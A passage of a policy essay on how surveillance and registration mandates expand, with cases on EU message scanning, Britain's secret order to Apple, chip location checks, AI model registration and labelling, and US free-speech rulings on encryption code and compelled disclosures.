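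The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 would have let authorities order scanning even in encrypted services. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament rejected this, as did the member states after years of negotiation. The version the member states approved in November 2025 dropped compulsory scanning.

Meanwhile, a temporary law from 2021 allowed companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that on 26 March 2026 members voted 311 to 228 against extending it, and it lapsed on 3 April. In July the EU reinstated it until April 2028, but CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* notes that Parliament had added an exemption for end-to-end encrypted messages. The expiry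 date forced another vote, which opponents used to narrow the law, but it did not end the scanning.

Negotiators are now trying to agree on a permanent law. At least nine governments want to let companies search for new images and for adults grooming children, as well as for known images. Companies can find known images by comparing hashes, but finding new images or grooming requires software that interprets pictures or conversations, which is much more prone to error. Supporters answer that scanning helps police identify victims, and that a list of known images can't reveal a child whose abuse is new. Parliament wants to allow searches only for known material, and only if they target specific users and a judge has approved them.

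In late November the negotiators provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law, but that may change. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that Ireland, which chairs the member states' talks, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warned that companies might then scan messages on the phone before encrypting them. It is uncertain whether the negotiators will finish on 8 December, as planned.

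### Britain's order to Apple

On the day Apple abandoned its scanning plan, it announced Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys to iCloud backups on the user's devices. Apple can't read those backups, even if a court orders it to. In early 2025 the British government responded with a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to maintain the ability to help investigators.

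Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* gives a timeline. The Washington Post revealed the order on 7 February 2025, and press reports said it covered users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew the feature from British users later that month and went to court. American officials objected strongly. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had replaced the order with one limited to "British users", a term nobody has publicly defined. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Apple had challenged the new order too.

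For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny any of this. On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, ruled that the government had not justified its silence and confirmed that the notice existed. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that the tribunal will consider whether the notice is lawful in the first half of 2027. Nobody has published the notice's contents. Two days after the ruling, users outside Britain could still turn the feature on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

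The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help, and compares accessing a backup to searching a house with a judge's permission. Apple could indeed read most backups before it introduced the feature. Officials defended CALEA similarly, as a way to preserve wiretaps that new technology threatened. But people can't judge whether the notice preserves a power or extends it without knowing what it requires, and Apple is not allowed to tell them.

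The narrowing of the order is evidence that foreign pressure can limit a demand's reach. But it happened only because someone leaked the order and the United States objected. A smaller country might have had much less influence.

### Conditions that made extension possible

Five conditions recur in these cases, and removing any of them gave opponents a better chance.

| Condition | Where it helped extension | Where its absence hindered extension |
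|---|---|---|
| Capability already installed | Printers mark every page, whatever its purpose | Apple never launched its scanner |
| Broad statutory wording | The FCC used the clause on replacing telephone service | CALEA's rule on decryption was explicit |
| Secrecy | Printer buyers and iCloud users could not object to what they did not know | The leak of the British order let American officials object |
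| Low added cost | A scanner needs only a new list, and carriers paid for the CALEA extension | India's rule would make services keep records of every message |
| No expiry date | CALEA was still in force when the FCC extended it 11 years later | The lapse of the EU's temporary law helped opponents to narrow it |

Of the five factors, broad wording seems to be the most important. Many broadband networks had to install new wiretap functions after the FCC's decision, so existing capability can't explain why the FCC extended the rules to them. Printer dots, by contrast, were a ready-made capability with no known statute behind them, and there is little public evidence of their use beyond forgery cases. Low cost is the weakest factor, since India adopted its rule despite the burden.

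These cases are all controversial, though, and monitoring systems that stayed within their original purpose attract less attention. The cases can therefore show how monitoring expands, but not how often.

### From a chip's location to its work

American law does not yet require location checks, but bills and plans already include several steps beyond them. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The Senate bill would require a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips. Representative Foster hopes to propose operating licences in 2027, which would make remote shutdown possible.

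Two of the five conditions are clearly present. The committee's version accepts almost any kind of security mechanism, and the Secretary of Commerce could later require "enhanced" ones without returning to Congress. That power resembles the clause the FCC used. Software checks would also leave a capability in place, because a manufacturer that can update a chip's firmware to report its location can update it again. On-site audits leave nothing in the chip, so inspectors would have to return for each new question.

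Secrecy is less of a worry. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies would run the checks openly and reports to Congress would be unclassified. An owner can also see when a timing check is taking place.

Adding a user's name to a location record is easy, but reliably reporting a chip's workload still needs years of research, so an expansion from location to workload is only a fear for now. The justification for it would be obvious, however. If location checks worked, smugglers could rent chips abroad instead of moving them, and officials could argue that they needed to know what the chips were doing to keep the export controls effective. The same argument, that new requirements are needed to preserve an existing power, succeeded with CALEA.

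Every chip covered by the Act would be outside the United States. Foreign governments could object, as the United States did to the British order, but few have as much influence over the United States as it had over Britain.

### From notice to permission

Moving from registering models to approving them would give the state more control, but not necessarily more surveillance, because the files describe companies and their models rather than private individuals.

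China already requires approval for many AI services offered to the public, and the European Commission can restrict a model after its release. New York's law is worded broadly enough that the state can add reporting duties by regulation. American senators are negotiating over a federal power to block unsafe models. Some people fear a general requirement for approval before release in the EU and the United States, but neither has one.

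This kind of control does not require a register. The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on export law, and no federal register of models existed. People who fear licensing should probably pay at least as much attention to old, broadly worded laws as to new filing requirements. Secrecy is also a problem in the voluntary federal framework, because its threshold is classified, so outsiders could not tell if officials lowered it.

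### From an AI label to a name

Printer dots are the closest precedent for output tracing. California's unique identifier could work like a printer's serial number if a company chose to record who made each item. The EU's mark only has to show that content was artificially generated, so tracing users there would require a different mark or a separate log.

In China, the law already partly extends to identifying users, through rules on verifying them and keeping records of unlabelled content. Elsewhere, this extension is a realistic fear because it would take little extra work. Many AI companies already store conversations with account details, so a government would only have to order them to keep the records longer and search them.

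Courts can order AI companies to keep users' conversations without a labelling law. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. The order, which lasted until September, had nothing to do with crime or tracing AI content. It applied even to conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete.

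Whittaker gives a more personal example of how stored records can be used. Jessica Burgess, a mother in Nebraska, went to prison after Meta gave police unencrypted messages about her daughter's abortion. The case shows that police can use whatever readable records a company has, even if the company kept them for its own reasons. It doesn't show a new law being applied to old records. Whittaker connects the prosecution with the Supreme Court's abortion ruling of June 2022, but police had obtained the messages shortly before that ruling, under an older state law.

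The table lists the main steps for all three kinds of mandate.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| From a chip's location to a central record of its user | Proposed in the House committee's version |
| From location to permission to operate | Planned by Foster for 2027 |
| From location to details of the workload | Feared, although researchers have designs |
| From notice of a model to a power to restrict it | Law in the EU, under negotiation in the US Senate |
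| From notice to approval before release | Law in China for many public services, feared in the EU and the US |
| From a general AI label to a unique mark | Law in California and China |
| From a unique mark to a user's identity | Partly law in China, feared elsewhere |

### Can a statute forbid the next step?

Supporters of chip tracking reply that Congress can forbid the steps people fear. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites the bill's clause on kill switches and geofencing as proof that the comparison with Clipper fails. CALEA partly supports this reply, because its explicit rule on encryption stayed in force when the law was extended to the internet.

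But CALEA also excluded information services, and the FCC still managed to cover part of what they did. It could do this because the exclusion depended on a category of company, and another clause in the same law let the FCC change who belonged in a neighbouring category. The rule on decryption was drafted differently, and described a particular act that carriers did not have to perform.

The Chip Security Act's protective clause is fairly specific about kill switches. It would be stronger if it also prohibited the government from collecting information about a chip's workload and required Congress to approve each enhanced mechanism. The clause limits only this Act, so it would not stop Congress from passing Foster's licensing bill or a manufacturer from adding a kill switch on its own.

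No statute can bind a later legislature. The EU exempted encrypted messages from scanning in July 2026, and by December governments were discussing whether to leave that protection out of the permanent law. A ban still helps, because officials who want to remove it must do so in public, where opponents can organise against them. For output tracing, legislators could also prohibit companies from keeping the records that link a mark to an account. A later government could repeal that prohibition, but it could not identify people from records that were never kept.

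## What the encryption lawsuits mean for registration and labelling

A constitutional right is harder to remove than a safeguard in a statute. In the United States, the main constitutional argument against encryption controls was that they violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. Three people made this argument in court in the 1990s, all to challenge the export rules rather than key escrow. The courts' rulings were much narrower than people suggest when they cite these cases as proof that code is speech. That broader principle might protect someone who publishes an AI model's weights or refuses to file a report about it.

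### Permission to publish

A prior restraint is a rule that stops people from publishing until an official allows it. American courts distrust such rules more than laws that punish publication afterwards, because an official can suppress a work without a good reason and writers may censor themselves to stay in favour. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out three safeguards for a licensing scheme:

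- The official must decide within a short, fixed period.
- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
- The censor must go to court to suppress the work, and must prove its case there.

Judges disagree about whether the last safeguard applies to every kind of licence.

### Bernstein, Karn and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote Snuffle, a program that turned a one-way hash function into a cipher. The export rules controlled ciphers but not hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show that this distinction was absurd. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself, because it left out the hash function. The State Department still told Bernstein he needed a munitions licence to publish the code, a set of English instructions or the academic paper about the method. It dropped the licence requirement for the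 paper in June 1995, after Bernstein had sued.

Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), and again in August 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the rules. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision. The scheme therefore lacked at least two of the *Freedman* safeguards.

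The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs. It took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool, since most people want to use it rather than discuss it.

Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Judge Patel.

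Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to his press release, which McCullagh (2002) republished in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*, the government said at a hearing in October 2002 that it would not enforce several parts of them. Judge Patel ended the case in 2003. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* says Bernstein lacked standing to sue, while Bernstein's account on cr.yp.to says the dispute was not ripe. Either way, no court decided whether the rules of 2000 were constitutional.

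In 1994 the State Department let Philip Karn, a network engineer, export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed source code for several ciphers, but classified a floppy disk containing the same code as a munition. Karn sued. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed that the code was speech but still ruled against him. Because the government wanted to keep foreign targets from encrypting their messages and had no objection to the ideas on the disk, Richey applied a fairly lenient test from a case about burning draft cards. A restriction passes that test if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and limits speech no more than necessary. Richey would not second-guess the president on whether the controls still helped when the same code was available abroad.

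An appeals court sent Karn's case back to the lower court in 1997 because the rules had changed. Karn let it end after the January 2000 rules freed public source code, and wrote that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted" (Karn, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, 2000).

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department said that four of the five programs he submitted needed an export licence, although he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also said national security could outweigh that protection, and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

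### Is all code protected speech?

By June 2000 only one appeals court ruling protecting source code still stood, *Junger*. Karn wrote that month that there were two, but the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion nine months earlier. The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* accurately described *Junger* as applying the First Amendment to programming code. This means the government has to justify a restriction on code, but it can still win. In 2001 the appeals court in New York treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld the ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

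The most detailed recent ruling is the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), about computer files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey had made it a crime to send such files to residents who were not licensed gun manufacturers. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover all code, reasoning that robbing a bank can teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a free-speech right to rob a bank. It said judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint included too few of these facts, and it had turned down a chance to add them.

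The court refused a rehearing in April, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *No. 26-184* (2026). If the justices take the case, their answer could matter more to AI developers than all three encryption lawsuits.

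### The encryption duties that survived

Since no court ruled on the rules of 2000, the government could keep them and loosen them at its own pace. The Export Administration Regulations have included five main duties:

- **Classification requests.** For more sensitive products, such as some network equipment and cryptographic toolkits, a company sends technical details to the Bureau of Industry and Security and generally waits 30 days before exporting.
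- **Registration, from June 2010 to September 2016.** A company answered questions about itself and its products and received a registration number. It could then classify many less sensitive products itself, without the 30-day wait.
- **Annual reports.** By 1 February, a company lists the products it classified itself the year before. Since 2021 most mass-market products have been exempt.
- **Sales reports.** Twice a year, exporters of certain sensitive products report sales, including some buyers' names.
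- **Notices for public source code.** Since 2021 the notice, an email to the bureau and the NSA, has applied only to code that uses non-standard cryptography.

These duties are an example of registration without access to keys. Officials learned that a product existed and sometimes how it worked, but the filing gave them no way to read a customer's messages.

A volunteer who published free software had to find out that the rule existed and send one email. Companies needed staff or lawyers who understood the categories. Even small developers still face some of this burden, since Apple asks anyone submitting an app whether it uses encryption. Mistakes with the remaining licences can be expensive. In 2014 the software company Wind River agreed to pay $750,000 for exporting encryption software without the required licences to buyers that included foreign governments.

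There is no well-known case of a stolen filing exposing users, or of officials using the registry to weaken a product. This is only moderately reassuring, because the filings are confidential and informal pressure might leave no public trace. Pressure was a problem under the older licensing system. The Ninth Circuit cited the National Research Council's finding that companies avoided criticising the export process because they depended on the officials who ran it. Officials have much less power of that kind when they can't refuse a filing.

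When the government dropped the registration step in 2016, it moved some of the questions into the annual report.

### Is publishing model weights speech?

No American appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. Weights are harder to defend as speech than Snuffle's source code, because a programmer can read source code but nobody can read billions of numbers and understand the ideas in them. In that respect weights resemble object code, whose status as speech the Ninth Circuit left undecided.

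Under the Third Circuit's approach, the answer could depend on who publishes the weights and why. A university group that posts weights so other researchers can check its findings has a decent argument that it is communicating, while a company that delivers the same file to a customer for running a call centre has a weaker one. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) similarly said that technology companies' protection would depend on how "expressive" judges considered their code.

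Even if weights count as speech, the government's reason for restricting them would still matter. A rule against releasing models that can break into computer networks targets what the models do, so courts would probably apply the lenient test under which Karn lost. They would almost certainly strike down a rule against models that criticise the president, because it would target ideas.

A licence to publish weights would be most vulnerable to legal challenge if it copied the rules Bernstein challenged. Congress could reduce the risk by defining the dangerous capability, giving officials 30 days to decide and allowing a quick court appeal. The classified threshold in the current federal framework would be a serious problem in a compulsory system, because a developer can't easily challenge a standard it isn't allowed to see.

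### Filing before release

A notice requirement is easier to defend than a licence requirement because it leaves the developer free to publish. The Ninth Circuit contrasted the encryption export rules with building permits. A city could use permits against a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but they give officials little regular control over what anyone publishes. AI registration falls somewhere between the export rules and building permits. Like building permits, it applies to businesses, but it covers a product that some people publish to share ideas.

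A filing requirement can still be unconstitutional. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's requirement that people register for a permit before going door to door to promote a cause. The permit was free and the village issued it routinely, but the court objected to making citizens notify the government before they talked to their neighbours, partly because registering took away their anonymity.

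That precedent could be a problem for the disclosure statement that New York's RAISE Act requires before release. But the Act covers only very large companies, which were never anonymous. The same requirement would be much harder to defend if it applied to a student publishing a small open-weight model.

### Compelled reports

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, a state can generally require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies assess and report how their services might harm children, because it made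 the companies give opinions about controversial speech.

A model's release date and supported languages are clearly facts, but a summary of its catastrophic risks mixes test results with judgement. A company might therefore object that California's SB 53 makes it adopt the state's view of AI. It should help California that developers write their own safety frameworks and that the disclosures concern dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than lawful opinions.

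The leading current case involves another California law, AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The AI company xAI sued the state, and a federal district court in California refused to block the law while the case continued. On appeal, California defended the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. A ruling for xAI would encourage challenges to SB 53, though the dispute over training data also involves trade secrets, and a dispute over safety reports may not.

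The same appeals court recently paused some of California's climate reporting rules. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the state can make companies disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but can't, for now, make them report indirect emissions or climate-related financial risks. By analogy, requiring developers to report a count of training operations may be legally safer than requiring them to forecast what a model could do. The comparison is rough because the summaries of internal risk under SB 53 go to the state in confidence, while the climate reports are public.

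### Compelled labels

Courts have been less willing to uphold requirements to label AI content when they applied to political speech. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos of politicians, challenged California's AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election content and required labels on parody. In October 2024 a federal judge in Sacramento blocked most of the law, noting that a label of the required size would fill the screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 the judge struck down AB 2839 and ruled that federal law barred California from enforcing a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content.

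Kohls did less well in Minnesota, where a federal judge refused in January 2025 to block a law that punishes people who spread certain deepfakes before an election. His videos were labelled as parody, so the law probably didn't cover them, and the other plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited 16 months to seek an injunction. The judge did not decide whether the law violated free speech.

California's SB 942 has a better chance of surviving in court than AB 2839, because AI companies can comply with a hidden mark that doesn't change how the picture looks, and the mark contains factual information about how someone made it. A law that also made companies record which account created each item would face a different objection, that it threatens anonymous speech. In 1995 the Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out unsigned leaflets about a school tax, and such a law would require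 a record of who wrote every AI-assisted leaflet.

### The order against Anthropic

No court challenge to the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models appears to have become public. The government withdrew the order within weeks, so a lawsuit would probably have become moot, as Karn's did. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review, which would have left Anthropic mainly with constitutional claims.

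Those claims would have had some chance of success. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig, and vague official discretion had troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. But Anthropic was selling access to a service, not publishing the weights, so it would have had a harder time than Bernstein showing that the order restricted its speech.

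### Customer records and chip locations

American privacy law protects customers less than the speech cases might suggest. Investigators can subpoena a cloud provider for a customer's name, address, payment details and connection times. They need a court order for more detailed records and normally a warrant for the contents of files. Since 2018 they have also generally needed a warrant for a long history of a phone's location, because it reveals where a person has been. The location of a GPU in a data centre reveals much less, so a court would be unlikely to treat it the same way.

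Companies have some constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because a hotel had no chance to object before facing punishment. A law requiring data centres to hand over customer lists should therefore let them object first. The constitutional protection would help the foreign owners whom the Chip Security Act mainly affects less, since it generally doesn't cover foreigners' property abroad.

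European privacy law focuses on how personal data is handled rather than on searches. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to store information about an identifiable person, must keep only what a stated purpose requires, and must delete it when that purpose ends. An identifier on an AI-generated picture can be personal data if the company can link it to an account. The name of a person renting a company's GPU is also personal data, but the GPU's location usually isn't.

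The EU's highest court has also limited what governments can order companies to keep. In 2014 it struck down a directive that required telephone and internet companies to store everyone's communications records for at least six months. Later rulings allowed broad storage of some data, such as internet addresses, under strict conditions. A European law that made AI companies log every user's outputs in case police needed them would therefore face a serious challenge, even if the log contained only hashes and account numbers.
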